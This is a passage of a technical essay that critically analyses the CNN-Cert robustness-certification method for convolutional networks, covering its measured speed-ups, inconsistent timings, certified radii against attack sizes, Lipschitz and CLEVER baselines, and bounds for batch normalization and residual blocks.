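| Layers | CNN-Cert time (s) | Predicted speed-up over dense, (r/(mk))⁴ | Measured speed-up over dense Fast-Lin | Measured speed-up over sparse Fast-Lin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.06 | 474 | 11.7 | 20.9 |
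| 3 | 0.25 | 94 | 15.8 | 9.2 |
| 4 | 0.88 | 30 | 10.5 | 5.0 |
| 5 | 2.25 | 12 | 8.2 | 3.0 |
| 6 | 4.68 | 5.9 | 5.6 | 2.3 |
| 7 | 8.24 | 3.2 | 4.0 | 1.6 |
| 8 | 14.14 | 1.9 | 3.4 | 1.2 |

The advantage shrinks with depth, as the formula predicts, but much more slowly. It is far below the predicted value in shallow networks and somewhat above it in deep ones.

Part of the mismatch comes from the approximations in the formula. The formula uses a width of 24 positions for the widest hidden-layer kernel in the eight-layer network, but the actual width is 15. Because the width is raised to the fourth power, this correction alone raises the prediction from 1.9 to 12.

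We can avoid these approximations by counting the multiplications for the actual layer sizes. The counts below are for one set of coefficients for all the intermediate bounds, at one step of the search for the radius.

| | Four layers | Eight layers | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dense matrices, multiplications | 37.6 billion | 180 billion | 4.8 times |
| Dense Fast-Lin, measured time | 9.19 s | 47.44 s | 5.2 times |
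| Kernels, looping over the filter only | 8.8 million | 189 million | 22 times |
| Kernels, looping over two full widths | 32 million | 2.1 billion | 67 times |
| CNN-Cert, measured time | 0.88 s | 14.14 s | 16 times |

CNN-Cert's running time grows much more like the narrow count than the full-width count. From five layers to eight, where fixed overhead matters less, the time grows by a factor of 6.3, the narrow count by 6.6 and the full-width count by 15. So the program seems to scale better with depth than its published formula suggests. But timings alone aren't enough to determine how the loops work, because memory access and other overheads also take time.

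Constant factors also have a large effect on running time. At four layers, dense unrolling needs about 4,300 times as many multiplications as the narrow kernel count but takes only 10.5 times as long. Each dense multiplication must therefore be much faster, by a factor of about 200 if both programs run the same number of search steps and CNN-Cert computes separate coefficients for its upper and lower bounds. Processors multiply large dense matrices very efficiently because the data lie in regular blocks, and Zhang and colleagues point out that a standard library, BLAS, automatically spreads such work over several processor cores. The work is less regular with CNN-Cert's small kernels.

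In a two-layer network, there is hardly any substitution to speed up. The bounds on the single hidden layer come directly from its own filter, and only the class scores require substitution. Both programs therefore spend most of their time on fixed overhead, which the formula leaves out.

According to the instructions in Boopathy and colleagues' repository, Fast-Lin may take fewer search steps than CNN-Cert's 15. Where it does, the tables understate CNN-Cert's advantage per step.

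### Where the headline speed-ups come from

The CNN-Cert abstract reports speed-ups of up to 17 times over Fast-Lin, 11 times over CROWN and 366 times over Dual-LP. These maximums come from different comparisons.

The 17-fold speedup comes from the three-layer MNIST network with five filters and l_1 perturbations, where dense Fast-Lin took 4.43 seconds per image and CNN-Cert took 0.26. The speedup is nearly 16-fold for the other two norms, and it varies much more between networks than between norms.

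The 11-fold speed-up over CROWN comes from the eight-layer MNIST network with adaptive ReLU bounds and l_2 perturbations, where CROWN took 208 seconds and CNN-Cert took 18. The gain over Fast-Lin on this network is only 3.4-fold because CROWN was the slower baseline. In Zhang and colleagues' tests on a four-layer MNIST network, the second set of coefficients that adaptive bounds require made CROWN about twice as slow as Fast-Lin. Here CROWN took more than four times as long as Fast-Lin, and the CNN-Cert paper does not explain the rest of the slowdown. For l_1 perturbations, CROWN took 127 seconds and the speed-up drops to 6.8-fold.

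Boopathy and colleagues also list CROWN times for this network with same-slope bounds, which give speed-ups of 2.5 to 6.1. Those times exactly match the Fast-Lin times elsewhere in the appendix, so they are probably the same measurements. Reusing them would be legitimate, because CROWN with same-slope bounds is Fast-Lin, but these rows would then not be an independent test. For sigmoid, tanh and arctan networks, the speed-up over CROWN is between 9 and 11. The paper includes no sparse version of CROWN for comparison.

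The factor of 366 comes from the four-layer MNIST network with five filters and l_∞ perturbations, where Dual-LP took 853 seconds and CNN-Cert took 2.33. This comparison differs in kind because Dual-LP runs an optimizer, while CNN-Cert evaluates explicit formulas. For the other two norms, both methods were much faster and the ratio is about 270. This is the only convolutional network with a Dual-LP result. The authors mark Dual-LP as computationally infeasible on the larger networks in the main text.

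### Timings that disagree

CNN-Cert's running time for the same network often differs between parts of the paper. For the four-layer network in the Dual-LP comparison, its l_∞ time is 2.33 seconds in one table, 1.66 in another and 1.27 in a third. The average over 100 images is 0.98 seconds. For the eight-layer network, the time is about 14 seconds in the comparison with Fast-Lin and about 18 in the comparison with CROWN.

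Some of the differences between norms look like noise as well. The norm enters only in the closed form at the end of each substitution, so it should hardly affect the running time. But on the eight-layer network, dense Fast-Lin took 46 seconds for l_∞, 47 for l_2 and 112 for l_1. That one slow run raises the speed-up from 3.4 to 8.8. The tables give averages with no measure of spread, so they are strong evidence that one method is faster when the difference is tenfold, but not when it is 30%.

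At least one label also seems to be wrong. An appendix row labelled as a five-layer MNIST network has the same certified radii as the five-layer network for CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs. Its time of about 5.7 seconds should therefore not be compared with the 2.25 seconds for the actual MNIST network.

### Sparse matrices

Dense unrolling is a weak baseline for a network whose matrices are almost entirely zeros, and sparse unrolling is a stronger one because it can also exploit locality.

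If the program stores both matrices in each product sparsely, a row of the coefficient matrix holds only the entries of one neuron's kernel, and a row of the weight matrix holds only one copy of a filter. Multiplying them uses exactly the pairs that the convolution connects, which gives the narrow count above. CNN-Cert needs no fewer multiplications than such a program at any depth, but it can save bookkeeping. A sparse matrix has to record the position of every nonzero entry and repeat the filter at every output position, while a kernel's layout already determines where its entries belong.

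The measured results are consistent with this. CNN-Cert's largest speedup over sparse Fast-Lin is about 25 times, on the two-layer MNIST network for l_∞ and l_1 perturbations. But on that network sparse Fast-Lin took about 1.5 seconds, twice as long as dense Fast-Lin, even though the problem required very little multiplication. The speedup falls to 5 times at four layers and 1.2 times at eight.

It falls with the number of filters too, as these l_2 results show.

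| Speed-up over sparse Fast-Lin | 5 filters | 10 filters | 20 filters |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 4 layers | 5.0 | 3.5 | 2.1 |
| MNIST, 8 layers | 1.2 | 1.0 | 0.6 |
| CIFAR-10, 5 layers | 2.8 | 2.0 | 1.1 |
| CIFAR-10, 7 layers | 1.4 | 1.0 | 0.7 |

A value below 1 means CNN-Cert was slower. On the eight-layer MNIST network with 20 filters, CNN-Cert took about 422 seconds per image, which implies that the sparse program took roughly 250 seconds. Increasing the number of filters from 5 to 20 multiplied CNN-Cert's time by 30 and the sparse program's by about 15.

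The complexity formulas don't predict this effect, because n appears as n³ in all of them and cancels out. A likely reason is that the sparse program has high fixed overhead, which matters less as the matrices gain nonzero entries, while CNN-Cert's loops take about as long per multiplication as before.

Boopathy and colleagues write in their main text that CNN-Cert is also faster than the sparse version. It is, by a factor of 1.4 to 5.2, on the five networks they discuss there, but the appendix includes networks on which it is not. They acknowledge that the improvement decreases with network size, but the abstract compares CNN-Cert only with the unmodified, dense methods. For certifying a larger plain convolutional network on a CPU, the sparse Fast-Lin program in the same repository may be faster, though it uses the looser same-slope bounds.

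The appendix gives no dense timings for its networks with 10 or 20 filters, though these runs were not necessarily all infeasible. One of the networks is a four-layer MNIST network with 10 filters, and the main text reports a dense time of about 180 seconds for the same design with 20 filters.

### Is the cost similar to a forward pass?

Boopathy and colleagues also describe CNN-Cert as having "a similar cost to forward-propagation", the ordinary computation of the class scores for one picture. They are fairly contrasting its polynomial running time with that of exact methods such as Reluplex, but the statement is far off if taken literally.

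In a forward pass, each of the r²n neurons in a layer needs k²n multiplications, so m layers need O(r²mk²n²). CNN-Cert's published complexity is larger by a factor of m⁵k²n, and even the narrow count is larger by m³k²n. These factors leave out constants, so the actual layer sizes are again a better guide. A forward pass through the four-layer MNIST network with five filters takes about 293,000 multiplications. On the narrow count, one search step takes as many multiplications as 30 forward passes, and the full 15-step search takes as many as 450. For the eight-layer network, the figures are about 350 and 5,200.

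The comparison goes back at least to the CROWN paper, where Zhang and colleagues describe the O(mn³) time needed to bound the last layer as similar to forward propagation. In their notation, n is the number of neurons in a fully connected layer. A forward pass multiplies one vector by each weight matrix and takes O(mn²) time, so O(mn³) is the time needed to run n images through the network. CROWN's total time of O(m²n³) is mn times that of a single forward pass. *Towards Stable and Efficient Training of Verifiably Robust Neural Networks* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2019) gives the same factor.

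If the intermediate bounds are already known, backward substitution from a single margin takes about as much computation as a forward pass, because both use each connection in the network about once. The full method takes much more because it repeats the substitution for thousands of hidden neurons. CROWN-IBP, a training method by Zhang, Chen and colleagues, avoids this repetition by computing the intermediate bounds with interval arithmetic and running backward substitution only from the outputs. This makes it fast enough for training, but the interval bounds can be much looser than those from backward substitution.

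*Towards Evaluating and Training Verifiably Robust Neural Networks* offers a compromise called Relaxed-CROWN-v, which substitutes back through at most v layers and then inserts the linear bounds already computed for the layer it has reached. The number of substitution steps then grows as mv instead of m², so it is proportional to the depth m when v is fixed.

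## How large the certified radii are, and why

Boopathy and colleagues checked that unrolling does not change the certified radius, using an eight-layer MNIST network with five filters per layer. With same-slope ReLU bounds, CNN-Cert and the unrolled method both certified an average l_∞ radius of 0.0203, and with adaptive bounds both certified 0.0237. In the other two norms, their averages differed by at most 0.0001. So when CNN-Cert certifies a larger radius than an earlier method, it is usually because it encloses the activation functions more tightly.

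### The gain from adaptive ReLU bounds

The averages below are for the four-layer MNIST network with five filters. All three methods give valid certificates, so the largest radius is best.

| Certified radius | l_∞ | l_2 | l_1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast-Lin | 0.0406 | 0.1453 | 0.2764 |
| Dual-LP | 0.0456 | 0.1653 | 0.3121 |
| CNN-Cert-Ada | 0.0491 | 0.1793 | 0.3363 |

Adaptive bounds typically make the certified radii 21 to 23% larger than Fast-Lin's. The radii increase in all 57 cases the paper covers (19 plain convolutional networks, each with three norms), by between 11%, on a five-layer CIFAR-10 network, and 36%, on the eight-layer MNIST network with 20 filters. In their main text, Boopathy and colleagues report an improvement of around 8 to 20% over Fast-Lin and Dual-LP, which understates the gain over Fast-Lin.

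This gain comes from CROWN's rule for choosing the lower line and has nothing to do with convolutions. Zhang and colleagues had already found that CROWN improved on Fast-Lin by up to 26%. The rule can also make the bounds looser, as it did in the one-dimensional example above. On one residual network in the CNN-Cert appendix, it gives smaller l_2 and l_1 radii than same-slope bounds do.

### Why Dual-LP loses on one network and wins on another

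CNN-Cert-Ada's certified radii on the four-layer network are 8% larger than Dual-LP's, although Dual-LP should have an advantage. Dual-LP's linear program bounds each ReLU from below by two lines together, with slopes 0 and 1, and any lower line that CNN-Cert could choose lies on or below the higher of the two. With the same intermediate bounds, a fully solved Dual-LP could therefore never certify a smaller radius than CNN-Cert.

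Boopathy and colleagues do not explain this. Either the Dual-LP baseline had looser intermediate bounds or its optimizer stopped early. The first seems more likely, since Wong and Kolter's fast procedure for computing intermediate bounds gives the same values as Fast-Lin, while CNN-Cert-Ada uses adaptive lines at every layer.

The results for small fully connected networks fit this explanation. A two-layer network has only one hidden layer, and its values before the ReLU are linear in the pixels, so both methods compute their ranges exactly. With 20 hidden neurons, Dual-LP certifies an l_2 radius of 0.9312 and CNN-Cert-Ada certifies 0.7892, which is 15% less. The difference is 5% in l_1, and in l_∞ the two nearly tie at 0.0372 and 0.0371. Dual-LP also certifies larger radii on a three-layer version, by up to 10%.

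### Lines around tanh, arctan and the sigmoid

CNN-Cert's largest improvements over CROWN are on smooth activation functions. On the eight-layer MNIST network, its certified radii are 146 to 260% larger than CROWN's for tanh and 62 to 111% larger for arctan, but only 2% larger for the sigmoid. Boopathy and colleagues attribute the larger radii to more accurate lines bounding the activation functions.

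Wu and Zhang (2021), in *Tightening Robustness Verification of Convolutional Neural Networks with Fine-Grained Linear Approximation*, describe where CROWN's and CNN-Cert's lines differ. On the range [−2, 0.1], for example, tanh rises from −0.96 to 0.10. CROWN's upper line starts at the left end of the curve and is tangent to it at about 0.77, which is outside the range, so the line is higher than it needs to be. CNN-Cert uses the chord, which is the lowest possible upper line here. Zhang and colleagues mention the chord as an alternative for this case, but according to Wu and Zhang, CROWN still uses the tangent.

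For the lower line, both methods draw a tangent from the right end of the curve, touching it at about −0.05. Tanh is steepest around there, so the line drops to −2.00 at the left end, far below the curve. Wu and Zhang's program, DeepCert, instead uses the tangent parallel to the chord.

| tanh on [−2, 0.1] | Upper line at 0.1 | Lower line at −2 | Area between the lines |
|---|---|---|---|
| CROWN | 0.26 | −2.00 | 1.25 |
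| CNN-Cert | 0.10 | −2.00 | 1.08 |
| DeepCert | 0.10 | −1.27 | 0.65 |

The sigmoid probably gains so little because it is a stretched and flattened tanh, equal to (1 + tanh(y/2))/2. An input range of a given width covers less of its bend, so the choice of bounding line matters less.

DeepCert changes only these lines in CNN-Cert, so the difference between the two programs' radii measures the effect of the lines. In tests on 100 images, DeepCert's radii were 3 to 21% larger on plain MNIST networks and 1 to 6% larger on a plain CIFAR-10 network. The largest gain, 76.6%, was on a residual network. Wu and Zhang report a 286% gain over CROWN for the eight-layer tanh network, but most of that gain was already present in CNN-Cert, whose radius there was more than three times CROWN's.

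Further refinement of this kind seems to bring little improvement on plain networks. *Tightening Robustness Verification of MaxPool-based Neural Networks via Minimizing the Over-Approximation Zone* (2022) compares DeepCert with VeriNet and Ti-Lin, which have their own rules for choosing lines. On a five-layer CIFAR-10 network with sigmoid activations, all three certify an l_∞ radius of about 0.0048, and their l_2 radii are within half a percent of each other.

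A slow search still finds better lines in some cases. FROWN, an extension of CROWN that adjusts the lines by gradient steps, certified a radius of 0.111 on Wu and Zhang's eight-layer sigmoid network, compared with 0.099 for DeepCert. FROWN took about 5,200 seconds per image, while DeepCert took 16.

### Comparing two scores or bounding their difference

In the small network at the start, bounding the margin directly gave a better guarantee than bounding the two scores separately. The CNN-Cert paper nevertheless describes the final check as whether the lowest possible score of the predicted class c exceeds the highest possible score of the rival t. Wu and Zhang's algorithm has the same check.

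Suppose the linear bounds are f_c ≥ A_c·x + B_c and f_t ≤ A_t·x + B_t. Minimizing the first and maximizing the second separately reduces the margin between the bounds at x₀ by ε(‖A_c‖_q + ‖A_t‖_q). Minimizing their difference instead reduces it by ε‖A_c − A_t‖_q, which is never larger, by the triangle inequality.

Merging the scores before drawing lines avoids a further loss. Suppose f_c = 3a and f_t = 2a, where a is the ReLU of a value z between −1 and 1. The same-slope lines that bound a are 0.5z from below and 0.5(z + 1) from above.

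- Separate scores: f_c is at least −1.5 and f_t is at most 2, so the guaranteed margin is −3.5.
- Subtracting the linear bounds: the margin is at least 1.5z − (z + 1) = 0.5z − 1, so the guarantee is −1.5.
- Merging first: the margin is simply a, which is at least 0.5z, so the guarantee is −0.5.

The true minimum is 0. The first two calculations use the lower line for a in one score and the upper line in the other, although a has only one value at a time.

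CNN-Cert's measured radii probably come from bounding the difference between class scores rather than each score separately. Weng and colleagues designed Fast-Lin to bound the difference, and CNN-Cert's same-slope radii on convolutional networks match Fast-Lin's to within about 0.0001. Bounding the scores separately should have produced visibly smaller radii.

### The limit of layer-by-layer relaxation

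Salman and colleagues measured the most that better bounding lines could achieve. For ReLU networks, they solved the tightest relaxation that treats each nonlinear layer separately, using exact linear programs for both the intermediate bounds and the final margin. The experiments took more than 22 years of processor time on a cluster of 1,000 machines.

They compared the resulting l_∞ radii with the perturbations that PGD, a strong gradient-based attack, found on ten images from each dataset. On MNIST networks trained normally or on adversarial examples, PGD's perturbations were still 1.5 to 5 times as large as the certified radii. The optimal relaxation gave radii only slightly larger than those from Wong and Kolter's fast procedure.

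A second experiment measured robust error, the share of test images that a network misclassifies or that have an adversarial example within a given distance. For a normally trained MNIST network with two hidden layers of 100 neurons and perturbations of 0.02, an exact solver with a time limit placed the robust error between 10.2% and 13.5%. The optimal relaxation gave an upper bound of 26.4%, and the fast procedure gave one of 35.1%.

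Salman and colleagues suggest several reasons for this gap. Each relaxation assumes that the neurons of a layer can take any combination of values within their separate ranges, although many of these combinations never occur. Loose ranges in early layers also make later ranges looser, and every ReLU whose range crosses zero adds error. CNN-Cert has all three problems, and a better choice of lines only reduces their effect.

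### Distance from the true minimum

Only one network in the CNN-Cert paper is small enough for the exact solver Reluplex, a two-layer fully connected network with 20 hidden neurons. Reluplex finds an average minimum distortion of 0.0830 in l_∞. CNN-Cert-Ada certifies 0.0371, which is too small by a factor of 2.2. Dual-LP certifies only 0.0372, so the choice of lower lines explains almost none of the gap.

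For larger networks, the only upper limit on the minimum distortion comes from attacks. Boopathy and colleagues used the CW and EAD attacks, which search for a small perturbation that changes the prediction to a chosen class. The search follows gradients on an irregular function, so the perturbation it finds may be much larger than the minimum distortion. The ratio of attack size to certified radius therefore combines the errors of both methods. On the Reluplex network, the attack's average perturbation size of 0.0871 is only 5% above the average minimum distortion, so nearly all of the error is in the certificate.

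The table gives this ratio for several MNIST networks, using CNN-Cert-Ada.

| Attack size divided by certified radius | l_∞ | l_2 | l_1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected, 2 layers, 20 hidden neurons | 2.3 | 2.4 | 2.9 |
| Convolutional, 2 layers, 5 filters | 2.8 | 17 | 47 |
| Convolutional, 4 layers, 5 filters | 3.0 | 17.5 | 43 |
| Convolutional, 8 layers, 5 filters | 6.9 | 34 | 76 |
| Convolutional, 8 layers, 20 filters | 12 | 49 | 111 |

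The gap is larger in the eight-layer networks, and larger still with more filters. The biggest jump, however, is in l_2 and l_1 between the fully connected network and the shallowest convolutional one, and depth can't be the cause because both have only one hidden layer.

A likely cause is that the relaxation does not account for all neurons sharing one limited perturbation. For example, a network could apply a ReLU to each of 100 pixels with value 0 and add up the results. In any of the three norms, a perturbation of size ε can move each pixel by up to ε, so every ReLU has the input range [−ε, ε] and the upper line 0.5(y + ε), where y is its input. Summing these lines bounds the output by half the sum of the pixels plus 50ε.

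| Largest output | l_∞ | l_2 | l_1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| True value | 100ε | 10ε | ε |
| Linear bound | 100ε | 55ε | 50.5ε |

In l_∞ the attacker can raise all pixels by ε at once, and the bound is exact. In l_1 the absolute changes to the pixels can total at most ε, so the attacker can raise one pixel by ε or each of them by ε/100. The constant 50ε is still computed as if the attacker could use the full ε on every ReLU at once.

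Convolutional layers resemble this example because they have thousands of neurons that each depend on a small patch of the image. The fully connected network has only 20 hidden neurons, which all depend on the same pixels. Weak attacks may also account for part of the large ratios, but a much simpler certificate confirms that CNN-Cert is loose in these norms.

### When the global Lipschitz bound is better

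A function has Lipschitz constant L if moving its input by ε never moves its output by more than Lε. The smallest constant for a linear layer is the operator norm of its weight matrix, and for a ReLU layer it is at most 1. Multiplying the constants of all layers gives a Lipschitz constant for the whole network, and comparing that constant with the margin at x₀ gives a certified radius. In the 100-pixel example, this method gives the exact answer in all three norms because it tracks the total size of the perturbation instead of a range for each neuron.

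Its weakness is that it multiplies the worst case of every layer, even if no single input produces them all. It also ignores which ReLUs are inactive near the image. Boopathy and colleagues describe its bounds as very loose, and Weng and colleagues found such bounds usually too loose to be useful. Among the MNIST networks with five filters, this is true of those with three or more layers, but not of the two-layer network.

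| Layers | Lipschitz, l_2 | CNN-Cert-Ada, l_2 | Lipschitz, l_1 | CNN-Cert-Ada, l_1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.2574 | 0.1572 | 0.9868 | 0.3266 |
| 3 | 0.1219 | 0.2225 | 0.1698 | 0.5061 |
| 4 | 0.0491 | 0.1793 | 0.0269 | 0.3363 |
| 8 | 0.0017 | 0.0877 | 0.0000 | 0.1540 |

On the two-layer network, the Lipschitz radius is 1.6 times CNN-Cert's in l_2 and three times CNN-Cert's in l_1. Since both methods give lower bounds on the minimum distortion, CNN-Cert's radii must be smaller than the minimum distortion by at least these factors. The Lipschitz calculation takes about 0.0001 seconds, so running it alongside CNN-Cert and keeping the larger radius adds almost no time. In l_∞, CNN-Cert gives the larger radius on every network.

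The Lipschitz bound also certifies larger radii than CNN-Cert on a four-layer MNIST network with batch normalization, with 0.3023 against 0.0333 in l_2 and 0.1053 against 0.0604 in l_1. This result looks odd because the Lipschitz radius in l_2 is six times as large as for the same design without batch normalization, while CNN-Cert's radius and the attack size are both much smaller. A program that left out the scaling in the batch normalization layers could produce such a large Lipschitz radius, but the published tables are not enough to tell whether this happened.

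### CLEVER is an estimate

The experiments also include CLEVER, a robustness score by Weng et al. It samples points around the picture, measures how steeply the margin changes at each, and uses extreme value theory, the statistics of maximums, to estimate the steepest slope in the region. Dividing the margin by that slope gives an estimated radius.

CLEVER estimates the maximum slope from a finite sample instead of proving it, so its score is not a certificate. The sample can miss a small region where the margin falls faster, and then the score is too high. On LeNet without pooling, CLEVER's average l_∞ score is 0.1261, but the attacks succeeded with an average perturbation of 0.1240. If both averages cover the same images and targets, the score exceeded the minimum distortion for at least one image. On the two smallest residual networks, the l_2 score is more than twice the size of the attack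 perturbations.

CLEVER can also be too low. On the network that Reluplex solved, CLEVER gives 0.0526, 37% less than the true 0.0830, although Boopathy and colleagues describe it as close to the exact value.

### What the radii mean in pixels

If pixel values span an interval of length 1, one step of an 8-bit image is 1/255, or about 0.0039. The l_∞ radius of 0.0491 on the four-layer MNIST network then allows every pixel to change by about 12 steps. On the seven-layer CIFAR-10 network with five filters, the radius is 0.0042, just over one step. With 20 filters it is 0.0024, less than one step, so the certified ball contains no 8-bit image other than the original. It still covers smaller changes to the network's input, such as small rounding errors.

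The largest test was on Tiny ImageNet, a set of small colour photographs in 200 classes. For a seven-layer network with max-pooling, CNN-Cert-Ada certified an average l_∞ radius of 0.0003, less than a tenth of one 8-bit pixel step, and took about an hour and a half (5,490 seconds) per image. Same-slope bounds gave 0.0002. The attack's average was 0.4773, almost half the full pixel range and 85 times the CLEVER estimate of 0.0056, so the attack probably performed badly as well. The certified radius and the attack result are so far apart that they reveal almost nothing about how robust this network is, but the test does show that the program can run on a network of this size.

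### How far to trust the averages

Most of the paper's radii, like its running times, are averages over only ten images. Boopathy and colleagues repeated the test with 100 images for two MNIST networks, and on the four-layer one the average l_∞ radius changed only from 0.0492 to 0.0500. The average may change more for other networks. Wu and Zhang's 100 CNN-Cert radii for a sigmoid CIFAR-10 network have a mean of 0.021 and a standard deviation of 0.012, so an average over ten such images would typically be off by about 18%. This sampling error affects comparisons between methods much less, because the methods run on the same images.

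The radii are also targeted, meaning that each is computed against one randomly chosen wrong class, which is often not the one the network could most easily be made to predict. The averages therefore tend to overstate how far an image can change before the network might predict any other class.

Boopathy and colleagues trained their test networks for ten epochs, or passes through the training data, without any method for making them robust. They note in their repository that they did not particularly optimize the models for test accuracy. Training strongly affects how tight the bounds are. For MNIST networks that Salman and colleagues trained with Wong and Kolter's certified method, the attacks were less than 1.5 times as large as the certified radii. One of these networks had an exact robust error of 14.5% for perturbations of 0.1, and even the fast procedure guaranteed an error below 18.3%.

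A small certified radius can come from a fragile network or from a loose bound, so comparing radii may not show which architecture is more robust. Boopathy and colleagues suggest that CNN-Cert could help in the search for more robust architectures, since some designs have much larger certified radii than others. In the eight-layer MNIST network, however, going from 5 to 20 filters reduces the certified l_∞ radius by 38%, while the average attack size rises slightly, from 0.1641 to 0.1706. Choosing between these two designs by certified radius would favour the 5-filter network because it is easier to certify, with no evidence that it is harder to attack.

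## Batch-normalized and residual networks

After training, batch normalization and skip connections are both linear, so neither needs its own relaxation. They still affect the certificate. Batch normalization changes the weights that training produces. A skip connection gives each value a second path to the output, so the bounds depend heavily on how the method combines the two paths.

### Batch normalization and average pooling

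During training, a batch normalization layer subtracts the current batch's mean from each channel and divides by the batch's standard deviation. It then multiplies by a learned factor γ and adds a learned shift β. The output for one picture therefore depends on the other pictures in its batch. After training, the layer uses a fixed mean μ and variance σ² instead, and for an input value y it computes

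γ(y − μ)/√(σ² + ε_bn) + β = s · y + t,

with s = γ/√(σ² + ε_bn) and t = β − sμ. The small constant ε_bn prevents division by zero and has nothing to do with the perturbation size ε.

Boopathy and colleagues use s as the coefficient and t as the constant in both the upper and the lower bound, so the two bounds coincide and this step is exact. Backward substitution turns a coefficient A on the layer's output into A · s on its input and adds A · t to the constant. The sign of s matters only when converting a range for y directly into a range for the output. If γ is negative, so is s, and the upper limit of y gives the lower limit of the output.

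The batch-normalization layer can also be merged into a preceding convolution. If that convolution has filter V and bias b′, the merged convolution has filter sV and bias sb′ + t, where each output channel has its own s and t. For example, if a channel has mean 2, variance 4, γ = 3 and β = 1, the layer computes 1.5y − 2, ignoring ε_bn. Merging it into a convolution with filter (1, −1) and bias 0.5 gives the filter (1.5, −1.5) and the bias −1.25.

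If batch normalization comes after the activation function, it merges into the next convolution instead. If that convolution uses zero padding, the padded zeros are added after normalization and contribute 0. The merged bias near the border must therefore leave out the shift t at the padded positions.

Average pooling is also an exact linear step, a convolution that treats each channel separately and weights each of the n values in a window by 1/n. Boopathy and colleagues note that the range of the output is the average of the input limits. That range is valid, but substitution can give a tighter one. Suppose a window contains x and −x, with x between −1 and 1. Averaging the limits gives [−1, 1], while substituting gives 0.5x − 0.5x, which is always 0.

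### Bounding a residual block

The residual blocks in the CNN-Cert paper have two convolutions with an activation function between them, and a skip connection that adds the block's input h to the result:

y = V ∗ h + b′,

z = W ∗ σ(y) + b + h.

Boopathy and colleagues list residual blocks among the nonlinear operations that they bound, but the addition is linear and only σ needs a relaxation. The activation-convolution block from the plain network already bounds W ∗ σ(y) + b, so

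z ≤ A_act ∗ y + B_act + h.

Substituting the first convolution for y gives

z ≤ (A_act ∗ V) ∗ h + A_act ∗ b′ + B_act + h.

The last term can join the first. Let I be the identity kernel, which has a 1 at the output's own position and channel and zeros elsewhere, so that I ∗ h = h. The bound becomes z ≤ A_res ∗ h + B_res, with

A_res = A_act ∗ V + I,

B_res = A_act ∗ b′ + B_act.

The lower bound has the same form, with the lower versions of A_act and B_act.

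With 3-wide filters, A_act ∗ V is 5 wide. If one of its kernels is (0.1, −0.4, 0.3, −0.2, 0.1), adding I gives (0.1, −0.4, 1.3, −0.2, 0.1). The kernel stays the same width, and the skip connection requires one addition per output.

This only works if the branch's output has the same shape as h. When a block changes the number of channels or uses a larger stride, the skip path needs an adjustment. The code in the tutorial *Residual Networks (ResNet)* puts a 1-by-1 convolution there. If the skip path has a filter D and a bias d, then D replaces I and d joins the constant:

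A_res = A_act ∗ V + D,

B_res = A_act ∗ b′ + B_act + d.

A 1-by-1 filter covers one position but mixes channels, so it adds a number for every input channel at that position instead of a single 1. The tutorial's blocks also apply batch normalization after both convolutions in the branch, and this normalization merges into V and W.

A later neuron has a set of coefficients C on the block's outputs, rather than a single coefficient of 1. The skip path passes C back to h unchanged. The branch combines C with W, applies activation lines chosen by the signs of the resulting coefficients, and then combines the result with V. The coefficients on h are the sum of those from the two paths.

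*Automatic Perturbation Analysis for Scalable Certified Robustness and Beyond* (Xu, Shi and colleagues, 2020) turned this into an algorithm for any network whose operations form a graph without loops. The algorithm adds up coefficients wherever paths meet and moves past a value only after every path from that value to the output has contributed. The order matters because h is often the output of a ReLU, and the sign of its total coefficient then determines which of the ReLU's bounding lines to use.

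### A block with a single neuron

The smallest useful example has V = 1, W = −1 and no biases, so the block computes

z = x − ReLU(x), for x in [−1, 1].

The output is x when x is negative and 0 otherwise, so its true range is [−1, 0].

Bounding the two paths separately gives [−1, 1] for x and [−1, 0] for −ReLU(x), which add up to [−2, 1]. To reach −2, x would have to be −1 on the skip path and 1 on the ReLU path at the same time.

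Joint substitution keeps a single x. The upper line for the ReLU is 0.5(x + 1), and the lower line is λx for some slope λ between 0 and 1. Since the ReLU has a negative weight, the upper bound on z uses the lower line and vice versa:

0.5x − 0.5 ≤ z ≤ (1 − λ)x.

The lower limit is −1, which is exact for any λ. The upper limit is 1 − λ.

| Method | Range of x − ReLU(x) |
|---|---|
| Separate branches | [−2, 1] |
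| Joint, lower slope 0 | [−1, 1] |
| Joint, lower slope 0.5 (same-slope bounds) | [−1, 0.5] |
| Joint, lower slope 1 | [−1, 0] |
| True range | [−1, 0] |

The x in the branch cancels the x on the skip path completely when the slope is 1, but with slope 0 nothing cancels and the upper limit is no better than with separate branches.

The adaptive rule has a tie on this range because u = |l|. CROWN's original version chooses slope 1, which gives the exact answer. Xu and colleagues require u > |l| for slope 1, so their version chooses slope 0 and gives an upper limit of 1. In the one-dimensional convolutional example, which had the same tie, slope 0 was exact and slope 1 was loose.

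Bounding the two paths separately gives looser bounds with each block. *Fast Certified Robust Training with Short Warmup* (2021), a paper on training with interval arithmetic, notes that the widths of the two ranges add at a skip connection. If the branch's range is as wide as the input's, every block doubles the width, so the range is 32 times as wide after five blocks. The paper suggests starting training with the weights that follow each skip connection halved. Joint substitution reduces this growth whenever the two paths partly cancel.

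### Measured radii on residual networks

Boopathy and colleagues tested residual networks on MNIST, where ResNet-k has k blocks. These networks are smaller than common residual networks, which have 18 to 34 layers or more. As before, the radii are averages over ten images with random target classes.

| Network | Norm | Same-slope bounds | Adaptive bounds | Change | Attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
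| ResNet-2 | l_∞ | 0.0183 | 0.0197 | +8% | 0.0348 |
| | l_2 | 0.0653 | 0.0739 | +13% | 0.2892 |
| | l_1 | 0.1188 | 0.1333 | +12% | 4.8225 |
| ResNet-3 | l_∞ | 0.0179 | 0.0202 | +13% | 0.0423 |
| | l_2 | 0.0767 | 0.0809 | +5% | 0.3884 |
| | l_1 | 0.1461 | 0.1514 | +4% | 5.9454 |
| ResNet-4 | l_∞ | 0.0153 | 0.0166 | +8% | 0.0676 |
| | l_2 | 0.0614 | 0.0683 | +11% | 1.0094 |
| | l_1 | 0.1012 | 0.1241 | +23% | 9.1925 |
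| ResNet-5 | l_∞ | 0.0061 | 0.0062 | +2% | – |
| | l_2 | 0.0361 | 0.0283 | −22% | – |
| | l_1 | 0.0756 | 0.0525 | −31% | – |

On ResNet-2, the attack's l_∞ perturbations are 1.8 times as large as the certified radius, the smallest ratio for any ReLU network in the paper. The ratio rises to 2.1 on ResNet-3 and 4.1 on ResNet-4, so skip connections do not prevent the bounds from loosening with depth.

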